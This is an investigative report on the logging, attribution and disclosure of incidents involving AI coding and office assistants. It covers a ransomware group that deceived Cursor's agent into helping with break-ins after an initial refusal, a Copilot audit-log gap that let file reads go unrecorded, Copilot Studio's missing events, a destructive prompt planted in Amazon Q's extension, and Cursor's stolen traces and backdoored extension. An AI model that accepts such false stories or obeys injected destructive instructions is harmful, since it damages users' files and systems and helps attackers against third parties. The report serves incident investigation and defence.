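| GitHub Copilot audit log | Licences, policies, agent work on GitHub | Prompts typed on a local machine | User | 180 days | Business, Enterprise |

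### A commit at 03:12

Suppose a company finds a commit (a saved set of code changes) in its main repository, timestamped 03:12, under the name of a developer, Ana. She says she was asleep. The company uses Claude Code with Claude Enterprise, has enabled session transcripts, and collects telemetry with tool details switched on.

**The author line.** Git, the program that stores the project's history, takes the author's name and email from the settings on the machine that makes the commit, and it doesn't check them. Claude Code runs the developer's own copy of Git with her settings, as DeployHQ's *Claude Code Git & Source Control* explains, so an agent's commit carries her name. A colleague's commit would also carry her name if he had typed it into his own settings. The time comes from the machine's clock, which can be wrong. A cryptographic signature would show that someone or something had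 used her key, which an agent on her laptop might be able to use.

The commit message may contain another clue. By default, Claude Code adds a line naming the Claude model as co-author. Codex adds a similar line, which the user can change or remove, according to *Codex CLI Commit Attribution* (Vaughan, 2026). A user on Cursor's forum complains that Cursor adds such a line with no apparent way to turn it off (*Allow disabling "Made-with: Cursor" commit trailer*). GitHub's cloud agent makes Copilot the author and the person who assigned the task a co-author. These lines are all plain text that anyone can type or delete. Finding one on Ana's commit would be a reason to look for a session, but its absence would mean very little. A link to a session is better evidence because it leads to a particular record. VelvetShark reports that Claude Code adds one to commits from its cloud and Remote Control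 sessions, and that users can switch this off too.

The next place to look is the session trace on Ana's laptop. When Git makes a commit, it prints the first characters of the commit's *hash*, an identifier that it calculates from the commit's contents, author and time. Claude Code stores that output in the trace. If a trace contains `a91f3c2` and the hash of the commit in the repository begins with the same characters, that session made the commit, provided nobody has edited the trace file. The trace also shows what happened before the commit. It might contain a request at 22:50 to "get the tests passing and commit", followed by four hours of edits and failed tests, which would explain how the commit appeared while Ana was asleep.

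A trace can't show who typed the request at 22:50. If there is no trace, Ana or someone else may have deleted it, she may have disabled traces, or the session may have run on another computer. If it ran on another computer, the trace would be there, as it would have been when a stranger used De Swardt's account.

**Telemetry.** Since version 2.1.269, Claude Code's event for a successful `git commit` has included the commit hash and branch when tool details are turned on. The company's server has a copy of this event that Ana can't later edit from her laptop, and that copy confirms the match. But the event came from the laptop, so software that controlled the laptop could have falsified it before sending.

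If the source of the permission decision on the same call is `config`, nobody was asked at 03:12. If the source is the label for a one-time approval, a person chose "yes" in an interactive session, but in a session run by another program, that program may have given the answer. With tool details off, the collector would show only that the Bash tool had succeeded at about that time, as it would for any test run.

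Claude Code has no identity of its own, so the event lists Ana's account. That shows whose login the session used, but not who was at the keyboard.

**The administrator's log.** The transcript from Anthropic's servers should contain the same command. Its times are in UTC, so if Ana is in Berlin in summer, the company has to look for 01:12. Messages reconstructed from one request share that request's timestamp, so the times won't match Git's to the second. If the transcript agrees with the trace on Ana's laptop, probably nobody altered the local file. If the transcript is missing, the session may have used an API key or a personal account.

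The telemetry records the session's operating system and terminal type, but neither it nor the transcript proves which machine ran the session. The audit log may help, because a sign-in the previous afternoon from an unfamiliar address and device would suggest a stolen login. If Ana had used Cursor, the administrator would have the sign-in records but no prompts, and nothing in the audit log would connect a session to the commit.

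**The model provider's log.** Here Anthropic is both the vendor and the model provider, and the request number in its telemetry should match its own records. If the company ran Claude through Amazon Bedrock, Amazon rather than Anthropic would record which identity called the model and when. SenseOn notes that Amazon keeps prompts and replies only if the customer turns on a separate setting. Either provider's records could show that the model proposed `git commit` and that the harness later reported success.

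**The MCP server's log.** All of this assumes that Claude Code ran Git on Ana's machine, but it might instead have called an MCP server that creates commits through GitHub's API. Claude Code's telemetry would then not include the commit's hash, because it collects hashes only from Git commands run in a shell. It would show a call to an MCP tool and, if tool details were turned on, the tool's name and arguments. The server's log could link that call to the commit if the server's developer chose to record it. Without such a log, the company would have to infer the link from the fact that the call and the commit both happened at 03:12. If the whole team shares one credential on the server, GitHub's records won't identify Ana either.

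If every record agrees, the company can follow the commit to a telemetry event, a session, Ana's account and a prompt at 22:50. It still needs evidence from outside the tools to connect the account to Ana, such as its network records or her answer when asked whether she left a task running. It also needs the full trace to connect the prompt to the changes in the commit. If the commit also adds an unfamiliar download to the build script, someone has to read the files and web pages that Claude opened during those four hours and look for the text that suggested it.

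Five weeks later, with every setting at its default, the company would still have the author line, perhaps a co-author line, and the sign-ins in the audit log. The local record of a terminal session would be gone, and the telemetry and transcripts would never have been recorded.

### The Aur0ra sessions

A full trace can reveal a lot to someone outside the session. In a 2026 case, Aur0ra, a Russian-speaking ransomware group, left one of its servers open to the internet. Gambit Security, a Tel Aviv startup, found the server and reviewed 28 chat sessions between the group and Cursor's agent, according to a Reuters report carried by Business Standard. The sessions ran from 8 April to 21 May. The hackers deceived the agent into helping with break-ins at several companies.

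Gambit didn't name the victims, but Reuters read parts of the chat data and identified six, including a Belgian maker of cleaning products, a German manufacturer of garage doors and a Scottish body that inspects helicopter landing sites. Reuters could not have identified them from Cursor's audit log, even if the group had been an Enterprise customer, because the log omits prompts and replies, which contained the identifying details.

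The sessions also help show who chose each action. They contain the hackers' short orders and the agent's technical suggestions, including one to use a particular attack tool against a vulnerable machine. Gambit could also read some of the model's reasoning and see where it accepted the false story. Claude Enterprise transcripts never contain reasoning, so an investigator with only those transcripts would see the refusal and the later compliance but not the reasoning between them. OODA Loop adds that the material identified the model as the "thinking" version of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

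Even with these records, Reuters couldn't determine how much the agent had contributed to the break-ins, or whether each one had led to theft and a ransom demand. The sessions would not include work the hackers did by hand. They also don't show how many people were typing, and Reuters writes of "one or more" hackers. Reuters reported at least seven breached companies, while Infosecurity Magazine's *Threat Actors Abuse Cursor Agent AI to Assist Ransomware Operations* reported ten, over a period ending 26 May. Gambit may have had evidence beyond the 28 sessions.

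Cursor, SpaceX and Anthropic might have been able to fill some of these gaps, but they didn't respond to Reuters. The public knows about the agent's part because the criminals exposed their chat data by mistake and outsiders read it. The data was still online in July 2026, more than a month after the last session, so others could have read it too. Session traces are useful to thieves for the same reason that they are useful to investigators, and Cursor dealt with a theft of such traces in October 2026.

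## Microsoft 365 Copilot read files without logging it (2025)

Most gaps in the coding tools' logs come from settings that a customer can look up. A gap is harder to deal with when the log is switched on and the vendor documents it as complete. Microsoft 365 Copilot's log had such a gap until August 2025. Copilot is an office assistant, not a coding tool, but the case is an unusually clear example of how a vendor can correct an agent's log without telling the customers who rely on it.

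### How leaving out a link emptied the record

When an employee asks Copilot a question, Microsoft 365 adds a record to the employer's audit log. According to Microsoft's documentation, the record includes the user, the time, the application, and a field named `AccessedResources` that lists every file, email or other item Copilot opened to answer. For each item, the field gives the name, the location, any sensitivity label, and whether Copilot read, created or changed it. The record has identifiers for the prompt and the reply but not their text.

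The field matters because the log does not record Copilot's reading as ordinary file access. If an employee opens a salary spreadsheet, the log shows a file-access event under their name, but if they ask Copilot to summarise it, the log has only the Copilot record.

Zack Korman, chief technology officer of the security-training company Pistachio, found that Copilot could read a file without the audit log recording which file it was. In Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*, he describes asking Copilot to summarise a file without including a link to it. Copilot produced the summary, but the log did not show the file. heise's *AI assistant* describes the result as an empty log entry, and Office 365 IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) describes it as an audit event without the file's name. An administrator could therefore see that someone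 had used Copilot, and when, but not what Copilot had read.

The trick let an employee read files without the access being logged. It worked on any file they had permission to open but gave them no new access, because Copilot can reach only what the signed-in user can reach. Korman's example is an employee who collects documents before leaving to start a competitor.

Korman came across the flaw while testing a Pistachio feature that depends on the audit log, when he noticed that the entries were unreliable. He concluded that the same thing was happening to other customers by accident. He had no screenshot of an accidental case because Copilot had shortened his chat history, and nobody has published a figure for how often it happened. There is much stronger evidence that users could trigger the flaw deliberately, since Microsoft accepted his report and fixed it.

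Neither Korman nor heise gives a cause. Microsoft's software may have filled the field from the links in Copilot's answer instead of from the files Copilot had opened, which would explain the pattern. In that case, a user could change what was logged by rewording a request.

### Korman's report and an earlier warning

Korman found the gap on 4 July 2025 and reported it immediately to the Microsoft Security Response Center (MSRC). On 7 July MSRC marked the report "reproducing", which its published guide places before work on a fix. When Korman went to collect more evidence on 10 July, Copilot was already behaving differently. He worried that Microsoft would tell him it couldn't reproduce the problem. He asked what was happening, and MSRC changed the status to "develop" without explaining.

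On 2 August Microsoft told Korman that it would release the full fix on 17 August and that he could publish from 18 August. On a call on 14 August it told him that it did not plan to disclose the flaw. Customers learned of it from Korman's post and the press coverage.

Office 365 IT Pros then tested the fix with the kind of request that had caused the problem, asking Copilot to summarise a document without linking to it or listing it as a reference. In this single test, the audit record included the files.

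Korman later added to his post that Michael Bargury, chief technology officer of the security company Zenity, had found and disclosed the same flaw a year earlier. heise confirms that Bargury described errors in the logging of Copilot's file access in a talk at the Black Hat security conference in August 2024, about a year before Microsoft fixed the problem. It is less clear whether he also reported it to Microsoft privately. Neither account gives a date for such a report or a reply from Microsoft, and heise's statement that Microsoft had known for months may rest on the talk alone. heise also thinks attackers probably adopted the trick after the conference, but it cites no cases.

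### Why Microsoft issued no CVE

When Korman asked for a CVE number, MSRC replied that Microsoft assigns one "when customers need to take action to stay protected", and that this fix would reach Copilot automatically. Microsoft's *Anatomy of a Cloud Service Security Update* (2022) describes the same policy. It explains that a fix to a cloud service protects every user at once and usually requires nothing from them, and that Microsoft gave CVEs to cloud flaws only when customers or the industry had to act. The CVE Program's rules from 2019 also set that condition.

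Microsoft had publicly abandoned this policy more than a year before MSRC gave it to Korman as a reason. In *Toward greater transparency* (2024), the company promised to issue CVEs for critical flaws in cloud services whether or not customers needed to act. heise connects the promise with the theft of a master key for Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, presumably by Chinese attackers.

Korman sent MSRC a link to the policy. MSRC answered that it had rated the flaw "important", one level below "critical", so the promise did not apply. Nobody had told him about a rating until then. He accepts that this answer fits the policy. Microsoft seems to apply the policy to critical flaws. When the security company Varonis found a critical flaw in Copilot's search that could have exposed emails and files, Microsoft gave it a CVE although customers had nothing to install, according to Windows Report's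 *Microsoft Fixes Critical Copilot SearchLeak Vulnerability That Could Expose Emails and Files*.

Korman also objects to the policy itself. Microsoft is a CVE numbering authority, an organisation that may assign CVE numbers, and the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2025) applied to it that summer. Under those rules, an authority should disclose a flaw and assign it a number if the flaw could cause significant harm, or if anyone other than the vendor needs to act or assess a risk. "Should" means "recommended" there, so Microsoft broke no binding rule. But Korman's reading of the rules is better on this point, because a severity rating does not determine who needs to assess a risk. A hospital that uses the log to account for access to patient files has a risk to assess even if Microsoft rates the flaw "important".

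The same rules discourage authorities from treating a way of evading detection as a vulnerability, unless the product explicitly claims to detect what was missed. This would not have helped Microsoft, because its documentation stated that the log covered all the resources Copilot accessed, and Microsoft itself had classified the gap as a vulnerability.

In 2025, if a vendor refused to assign a CVE number to an unpublished flaw, a researcher in Korman's position had to go through the CVE Program's dispute procedure. The programme's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since 25 August, allow the researcher to ask a numbering authority of last resort for the number instead, provided the vendor accepts that the flaw exists.

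### Old entries after the fix

A year before Korman's report, Microsoft's security update guide already had a column showing whether customers need to act, so that they can filter out notices that require nothing from them. Microsoft added the column, and acknowledged in 2024 that some customers don't want to spend time on such notices. This answers the argument for saying nothing, which is that customers received the fix without doing anything and that many notices about repaired faults would make it harder to spot the ones that need attention.

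A better argument against a CVE is that CVEs suit cloud services badly. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, points out that a CVE normally refers to a software version that a customer can check, which doesn't work for a cloud service. An investigator can use the version of Claude Code on a developer's machine to judge whether to trust a logged refusal, but needs dates to judge Copilot's log. Korman's post gives 18 August 2025 as the date the logging problem ended. Bargury's talk puts its start no later than August 2024, but the exact date is unknown.

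The dates matter because a logging fix corrects only the entries written after it. Suppose a company investigated a departing salesman in June 2025 and found 30 Copilot records from his last week, 12 of which listed no files. Some of the 12 would be harmless, because many questions to Copilot don't require a file. Others might be records of Copilot summarizing customer lists. The investigator would have had good reason in June to treat all 12 as harmless, and a fix in August would not correct that conclusion.

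A company that knew about the gap could still look for the missing accesses. Microsoft 365 also keeps a compliance copy of Copilot conversations in the user's mailbox, and Office 365 IT Pros decoded one and read Copilot's full reply. The investigator could read the 12 replies and pick out those that summarise a document. The copies from June might not name the files, since Microsoft appears to have added the list of files only recently, and some copies may no longer exist. Still, heise's conclusion that the missing accesses can no longer be traced is probably too strong for customers who still have the conversations.

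The log may also have served as evidence outside the company. Korman mentions its use in lawsuits and by organisations that rely on it to meet the safeguards in HIPAA, the US health-privacy law. Office 365 IT Pros cites the law firm Redgrave as saying that if records show Copilot opened certain files for an employee, the other side in a lawsuit can demand those files. A company that relied on an incomplete log to answer that demand would unknowingly hand over too few documents. Neither source names a lawsuit or investigation that went wrong in this way, but without notice from Microsoft, the people affected would have had little reason to suspect a problem.

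Microsoft has told customers about comparable faults. In February 2024, Microsoft's *AccessedResources field populated in Purview for Meeting Copilot Interactions* (2024) told administrators that the same field had been empty for Copilot in meetings and would soon contain a link to the recording. That gap was easier to notice because the field was always empty, whereas the gap Korman found affected only some records, and a faulty record looked like a normal one.

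In January 2026 Copilot began summarising emails in users' Sent and Drafts folders despite labels that marked them confidential. Microsoft issued a service advisory, which TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* quotes. According to Fox News' *Why the Microsoft 365 Copilot bug matters for data security*, Microsoft also contacted some affected users to check that the fix worked, and said nobody had seen information they weren't authorised to see. Microsoft also applied the fix for the audit gap itself, and in that case too Copilot showed users only what they could already open, so neither fact explains why customers heard about the email bug from Microsoft but about the audit gap from Korman.

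Microsoft could also have told customers without a public CVE. In 2022 it described how it sends targeted notices to customers affected by an incident, sometimes only to make them aware of it. A message to Copilot customers on 18 August could have given the affected period, the type of record and a way to find suspicious entries, without giving attackers anything they could still use. When a vendor documents a log as complete and then finds that it was not, customers need to be told even after the fix, unless the vendor can restore the missing entries or show that none were missing.

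### Copilot Studio's missing events

Eleven days after Korman was free to publish, researchers at the monitoring company Datadog came across another gap, this time in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building custom agents. Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) describes the test. The researchers created an agent, changed its settings, shared it and published it, then waited 24 hours and searched the audit log. Four kinds of action that Microsoft documents as logged were missing:

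- changing how users of the agent must log in
- changing the agent's connection to Application Insights, the service that can record its conversations
- sharing the agent with other people in the organisation
- publishing a new version

Together these would have let an attacker with editing rights remove an agent's login requirement, turn off conversation recording, publish the agent, and then question it anonymously to extract its data. None of the three changes would have appeared in the audit log. The conversation would also have been missing, because Microsoft 365 creates a Copilot record only for logged-in users.

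Datadog reported the gap on 2 September 2025. Microsoft reproduced it within two weeks and rated it "important", the same rating it gave Korman's. It had all four events working by 5 October. Microsoft also reviewed a draft of Datadog's article and asked the researchers to retest, whereas Korman describes much less cooperation. For a fifth event, Microsoft decided that the logging was working as intended and corrected its documentation. Datadog's account doesn't mention a CVE or a notice to customers.

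When the researchers tested again in November, the login and Application Insights events had stopped appearing. Microsoft promised another fix for mid-January, after which one of the two events appeared some of the time. On 2 March 2026 Microsoft told Datadog that its engineers could not reproduce the fault. When Datadog published its article eight days later, both events were still unreliable.

Datadog sells tools that search these logs, so it benefits when customers worry about them, but its article also gives practical help that a vendor's notice could have included. For the period with missing events, it lists searches that still work, such as those for sign-ins to Copilot Studio and records of agents being created or deleted. These can show a security team who was using the tool at the time, but not whether one of those people removed an agent's login requirement. A team that has set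 an alert for that change may still not receive it.

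## A destructive prompt in Amazon Q Developer's extension (July 2025)

In July 2025, Amazon released a version of its coding assistant, Amazon Q Developer, that contained an outsider's instruction to delete users' files and cloud resources. The assistant comes from Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business. Developers can use it through an extension for Microsoft's editor VS Code, and a separate command-line program lets Q run commands. Amazon said that "no customer resources were impacted". That is probably true, but Amazon published little of the evidence for it, and its first description of the incident was wrong.

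### How the instruction got into a release

The extension's source code is public on GitHub, where anyone can propose a change through a pull request. AWS built these proposals automatically with CodeBuild, its service for compiling and testing software. According to *Memory Dump Issue in AWS CodeBuild* (AWS, 2025), a build runs the contributor's code, and the build environment's memory held the token that CodeBuild used to reach GitHub. A contributor could therefore submit a pull request whose code copied the token.

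The token had more permissions than it should have. According to AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), it was "inappropriately scoped" and let the intruder commit code to the repository. The release process then included that code automatically. The intruder also obtained the token for a second repository, the AWS toolkit for Microsoft's .NET platform.

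Michael Bargury, who had described errors in Copilot's logging in 2024, reconstructed the next steps on his blog, mbgsec (2025), using GH Archive, a public record of activity on GitHub. On 13 July 2025, an account named lkmanka58 opened an issue that called Amazon Q deceptive and useless. About twelve hours later, the account placed the destructive instruction in a backup file outside the main branch. Twenty minutes later, it changed the packaging script on the main branch to fetch the file and build it into the extension. The script did this only for production builds, so tests would not have included the file. The second commit also reused the message and author date of another contributor's harmless commit, which is possible because Git does not check either one.

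Amazon released the result as version 1.84.0 on 17 July at 20:29 UTC.

It is less clear how the intruder got the token. They told reporters that they had sent a pull request at the end of June from an account with no access and had received administrator credentials. Bargury found no activity by lkmanka58 in the repository that month, though the intruder may have used another account. He had still not seen the code that extracted the token when he spoke to The Stack for *Five questions for AWS after a troubling supply chain breach*. The article describes how an attacker can hide this step by adding malicious code to a harmless-looking pull request and removing it once the automatic build has run.

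The public evidence was also disappearing. In a second mbgsec post (2025), Bargury reported that the lkmanka58 account and its repositories were gone from GitHub. He could still read the commits in Amazon's repository because GH Archive had kept their identifiers, but he could no longer open the account's own repositories. The Stack reported that AWS appeared to be removing traces of the attack, and Bargury publicly asked what Amazon had asked GitHub to delete. Removing malicious code stops others from copying it, but it also makes outside investigators more dependent on Amazon's version of events.

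### Why the instruction is thought to have failed

When VS Code started the extension, the injected code tried to launch the Q command-line program and pass it the instruction, with options that trusted every tool and turned off interaction. The user would not have seen an approval prompt. The instruction targeted files in the user's home folder and, through any AWS credentials on the machine, servers, stored data and user accounts in the cloud.

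AWS attributes the failure to a syntax error. According to Amazon's CVE entry, reproduced in GCVE's *CVE-2025-8217* (2025), the injected code ran when the extension started, but the error prevented it from successfully calling the command-line program.

This explains some reports that seem to contradict Amazon. *Amazon AI coding agent hacked to inject data wiping commands* (Toulas, 2025) mentions users who said that the code executed without doing harm, and *CodeBreach*, by the security company Wiz, also says that it executed on users' machines. Both reports could be based on the injected code starting and then failing.

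The intruder told 404 Media that the defect was deliberate. According to SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with ‘wiper’ prompt* (2025), they called it a warning, meant to test whether Amazon would admit to poor security. Nobody can verify that motive. The access was dangerous either way, because the same route could have delivered working malware. iTnews' *Code syntax error prevented hacked AWS AI dev extension from running* gives direct deletion commands and an infostealer as examples.

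Amazon has not published an install figure for version 1.84.0, which was the newest release for about 31 hours, by GitHub's release times. Many reports put the number of people at risk at nearly a million, but SC Media's figure of 964,000 is the number of installs since the extension first appeared on Microsoft's marketplace. OECD's *Hacker Injects Destructive Commands into Amazon Q AI Coding Assistant* (2025), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, repeats the near-million figure. It also credits "safeguards" with preventing damage, when the only known obstacle was a mistake in the intruder's code.

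### Five days between the fix and the notice

Researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences reported the CodeBuild weakness to AWS, which found during its investigation that someone had already used it. AWS doesn't say when it received the report, but it must have known about the tampering by 18 July, when a change with three reviewers removed the malicious script at 23:21 UTC. Version 1.85.0 followed at 03:58 UTC on 19 July. Toulas dates that version to 24 July, but GitHub's release times contradict this.

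Amazon did not tell users why it had replaced the version. Tom's Hardware's *Hacker injects malicious, potentially disk-wiping prompt into Amazon's AI coding assistant* describes the replacement as silent and adds that Amazon changed its rules for outside contributions on 18 July. Corey Quinn, of the newsletter Last Week in AWS, complained that there was no changelog entry, advisory or CVE. He also wrote that Amazon had learned of the problem from a reporter's questions, which is unlikely because the fix came five days before the story.

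404 Media's *Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent* appeared on 23 July at about 14:00 UTC. Amazon published its bulletin eleven hours later, at 6 p.m. Pacific time, and then revised it. AWSInsider's *Formatting Flaw Foils Attempted Prompt Injection on Amazon Q* (2025) quotes an intermediate version.

| Date (2025) | Amazon's text | Account of the malicious code | Advice to users |
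|---|---|---|---|
| 23 July | Statement to the press | An "attempt" to alter the code; no customer resources affected | Update "as an added precaution" |
| 23 July, evening | First bulletin | Someone attempted a change; no effect on production services or end users | Update to 1.85 |
| By 25 July | Revised bulletin | Forensic analysis found the commit; its formatting kept it from working | Update to 1.85.0 |
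| 25 July, evening | Bulletin as it now stands | The code shipped in 1.84.0; a syntax error stopped it | Remove every copy of 1.84.0, including copies in derived products |
| 30 July | CVE record | The code runs at launch, but the error stops the call to Q | Remove 1.84.0 and update |

The first bulletin was wrong about end users, because the code had reached their computers. Amazon had removed the script and replaced the release about five days earlier, so it had good reason to know that the code had shipped. Either Amazon knew and the bulletin understated the incident, or it did not know and had no sound basis for telling the press it had "confirmed" that there was no harm.

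Amazon may have delayed because the CodeBuild weakness also threatened other customers' repositories. It published its bulletin on that weakness on 25 July, at the same hour as the final revision of its first bulletin. But it could have told users to remove version 1.84.0 without mentioning CodeBuild. The Information's *AWS Took its Time Disclosing Security Flaw in AI Coding Tool* notes that an earlier notice would have let customers check their computers at once, and reports that AWS spokespeople had not explained the delay on the record. Quinn, who had talked to AWS, praised its security teams but wrote in Last Week in AWS's *In the Bleak Theater of the Cloud* that its communication was by far the worst part of the affair.

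Amazon did issue a CVE, reserving the number on 25 July and publishing the record on 30 July. Its severity is 4.0 or 5.1 out of 10, depending on the version of the scoring system. Those medium scores rate the broken code and don't account for what the intruder could have shipped. Unlike the Copilot fix, this one required customers to act, because the tampered package was on their own machines. AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026) shows that Amazon again assigned CVE numbers to flaws in its Q plugins in June 2026.

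### What could support "No customer resources were impacted"

Amazon repeated the statement to Lazzaro (2025) in December 2025, for *AI coding tools exploded in 2025*, and referred her to the July bulletin. Quinn had argued that Amazon couldn't know it was true, because the planted instruction told Q to record its deletions in a file in the computer's temporary folder, which Amazon cannot read. He concluded that Amazon was assuming nobody had run the malicious version.

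Analysis of the code answers much of this objection. Amazon published the hash of the 1.84.0 package, so every unmodified copy has the same contents and the same mistake. If the mistake always prevents the call to Q, Amazon doesn't need to inspect anyone's laptop. But it hasn't said which line fails or how it tested the failure. An error in the extension's own code should occur everywhere, while an error in a command that the extension passes to the operating system could behave differently on Windows and on a Mac. A convincing test would cover each system, but even that test would cover only the code that Amazon found. Bargury told The Stack that, according to his research, the CodeBuild weakness affected many more repositories than the two Amazon named.

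Amazon's servers could provide a second check. Q uses a model that Amazon hosts, so a successful call would have sent Amazon the planted instruction, followed by the output of any commands. Amazon could search its requests from 17 July onwards for that instruction. Finding none would be strong evidence that no call succeeded, provided that Amazon had kept the text of the requests. It has not said whether it searched. This check is possible only because the intruder planted an instruction for a model, since an infostealer would have sent nothing to Amazon's model servers.

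Download counts would show how many machines could have been affected, but not what happened after installation. They would also exclude copies in derived products, which Amazon told users to remove in its bulletin.

Telemetry from the extension could show how many copies of 1.84.0 started, though it might not record a separate program that the injected code launched. It would also miss developers who had opted out. According to AWS's *Opt out of data sharing in the IDE and command line*, each developer decides whether to share this data, and an employer's administrator can't change the setting. Customers therefore can't make their own records complete, whereas Claude Code's managed settings let them do so.

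The best record for the cloud half of the instruction is CloudTrail, AWS's log of activity in customers' accounts. If Q deleted a server or user account, the deletion would appear there under the developer's credentials, so an investigator would have to look for unusual bursts of deletions or ask the developer. By default, CloudTrail does not record the deletion of individual stored files. It does not cover files on a laptop at all, and "customer resources" is ambiguous here because AWS normally uses "resources" for things in its cloud.

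Suppose the instruction had worked on one developer's computer on 18 July and deleted her project folders, and that she had no AWS credentials on the machine and had turned telemetry off. The download count would include her installation, CloudTrail would have no record of the attack, and only the requests on Amazon's servers could reveal what had happened. The file listing the deletions would be in her computer's temporary folder, which many computers empty when they restart. By the evening of 23 July she might well have restarted, blamed a disk fault and restored a backup, and the first bulletin would then have told her that the issue had not affected end users.

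No such case has come to light, and the users who said they saw the code run reported no damage. Given this and the syntax error, Amazon's statement is probably true. A vendor that wants others to accept such a statement should explain the failure in enough detail for them to reproduce it, give the number of installations, and name the records it searched and the period they cover. It should also tell users what only they can check, while the evidence still exists.

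Amazon came closer to this standard in January 2026. Wiz had found that another weakness in how AWS used CodeBuild let outsiders trigger builds meant for trusted contributors. It also found that the protection AWS had added after the Q incident missed one process whose memory contained a token. In its bulletin, AWS (2026) wrote that it had audited the logs of its public build repositories and the associated CloudTrail logs, and that nobody else had used the weakness. Amazon could search those logs itself because any abuse would have begun in its own build systems. With the Q extension, part of the evidence was on customers' laptops, and customers needed to know by 19 July to look for it.

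## Stolen session traces and a tampered extension at Cursor (October 2026)

On 29 October 2026, fifteen months after Amazon shipped an intruder's instruction in its Q extension, Cursor's extension marketplace served altered copies of Anthropic's Claude Code extension for about 11 hours. The copies tried to give intruders access to any computer that installed them. The intruders had used old session traces, some of which contained working credentials, to find part of their way in. Such traces are useful for investigating an incident, but Cursor had apparently kept these for training models.

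### From an access key to the marketplace

Cursor used Fireworks AI, a company that runs AI models for other businesses, to train models and to answer some of its users' requests. It shared data with Fireworks through a cloud storage bucket and issued an access key that could read the files but not change them. Intruders broke into Fireworks and stole the key. Cursor described what happened next in an incident report on 13 November, which Network Security Magazine's *Cursor Says Stolen Fireworks AI Key Led to Trojanized Claude Code Extension* and TecnoAndroid's *Cursor violato* summarise.

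The intruders used the key to copy session traces from the bucket. Most dated from 2025, and all came from people who had not turned on Privacy Mode, so Cursor could use their data for training. Some traces contained unmasked API credentials, which an agent can pick up by opening a configuration file. According to TecnoAndroid, Cursor put the share affected at less than 0.05% of users for the traces and less than 0.01% of customers for the credentials.

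The intruders then used those credentials to get into online services that Cursor uses to run its business. A customer's credentials would not normally give access to them, and neither summary explains why these did. The most likely explanation is that some of the traces came from Cursor's own staff, who presumably use Cursor to write software. In those services the intruders found archived code that was not in production use, customers' contact details, usage figures, some support records, summaries of some conversations with the agent, and credentials that users had previously sent to Cursor's support team.

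Cursor's monitoring detected the unusual activity. The company revoked the Fireworks key, replaced the exposed credentials and switched off some internal services, but the intruders already had a separate credential that let them publish extensions. On 29 October they used it to place altered copies of Claude Code, versions 2.1.312 and 2.1.313, in the cache that feeds the marketplace. CNA gives the hours as about 2:27 a.m. to 1:35 p.m. Pacific time. Cursor detected the last malicious activity on 1 November.

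It is unclear how long Cursor had to stop this, because Fireworks was breached twice and neither summary identifies which breach exposed the key. On 6 October Fireworks found that someone had used its internal credentials to read customers' environment variables, where software often keeps passwords and keys. On 24 October someone reached its development machines through the cloud provider that hosted them. If the key leaked in early October, the intruders had about three weeks to search the traces, and Cursor may have had an early warning, since Fireworks notified affected customers between 7 and 9 October. If it leaked on 24 October, the whole sequence of events took five days.

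### What the altered extension did

The intruders put their code at the start of the extension's main file and left the rest working. The code ran as soon as the editor loaded the extension, even if the developer never opened Claude Code. Help Net Security's *Claude Code extension poisoned with persistent SSH backdoor* (2026) describes an analysis by the Mac security company Phorion. According to Phorion, the code added the attacker's key to the list of keys that may log in to the computer through SSH, the standard tool for remote login. It then opened a connection to the attacker's server, through which the attacker could connect back. It also installed a startup item so that it would run again after a restart, and it retried the connection about every 60 seconds.

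The code sent the attacker the computer's name, the username, the email address from the developer's Git settings and the public IP address. It also sent the names of up to 40 environment variables that looked like credentials, though not their values. Calum Hall, Phorion's chief executive, noted that the names would let an attacker see which computers held cloud credentials and were worth targeting first.

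As with the Amazon Q extension, mistakes in the intruder's code limited the damage. TecnoAndroid's *Claude Code, estensione falsa su Cursor installava backdoor SSH* explains both. On a Mac, the code checked whether remote login was off, but without administrator rights it got only an error message, so it did not turn remote login on. On Windows, it tried to start the SSH service through a Unix shell that a standard Windows installation lacks. On many computers, the attacker therefore could not log in.

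Much of the code still worked, installing the attacker's key and the startup item and sending out the data. On a Mac whose owner already used remote login, the attacker could log in. Phorion also found a startup entry for Linux, where developers often work on servers that always accept SSH logins. Cursor published clean-up scripts for macOS and Windows, and Mynavi News' *Claude Codeを装う悪意ある拡張機能がCursorで配布、SSHバックドア設置を試みる* (2026) describes the affected users as people on those two systems. Neither account mentions instructions for Linux.

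### Two weeks between the first notice and the cause

Cursor published a notice on 30 October, the day after it removed the extension. Amazon had taken five days and had first told users they were not affected. Cursor also said that at most 5,000 users were reached, while Amazon never published an installation figure for its tampered release.

| | First notice, 30 October | Notice by 5 November | Report, 13 November |
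|---|---|---|---|
| Tampered versions | 2.1.313 in early reports | 2.1.312 and 2.1.313 | 2.1.312 and 2.1.313 |
| Users reached by the extension | At most 5,000 | At most 5,000 | At most 5,000 |
| How the intruders got in | Not given | Not given | Fireworks key, traces, internal services, publishing credential |
| Data copied from Cursor | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Traces, support data, contact details, archived code |
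| Advice on the extension | Look for the attacker's SSH key; isolate the computer; replace credentials | The same, with a full rebuild if the computer can't be shown to be clean | Follow the same recovery steps |

The advice was good because it covered what only users could check. Cursor told them to look in their SSH key file for an entry labelled `svc-telemetry`, and warned that uninstalling the extension might leave the startup scripts running. It also advised using a different, trusted machine to replace every credential the affected computer could reach. To find out whether anyone had used the backdoor, Phorion advised searching SSH logs for local logins with that key, because the attacker would connect through a tunnel that made a login seem to come from the developer's own computer.

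Because the reported version numbers changed, a developer with version 2.1.312 who read only the early reports might have concluded that they were not affected. TecnoAndroid still named only 2.1.313 in early November. Business Today's *Cursor flags malicious Claude Code extension, up to 5,000 users affected* presented Cursor's upper limit as a confirmed total of 5,000 people.

Cursor's reassurance about remaining risk was less well founded. It wrote on X that it had put the marketplace back online "after confirming there is no further risk", but according to its later report, the last malicious activity came on 1 November. Cursor may have meant only the marketplace, which it had rebuilt with new keys, and nothing suggests that the altered extension returned. However, people whose credentials were in the stolen traces could also have read the post, and they were still at risk.

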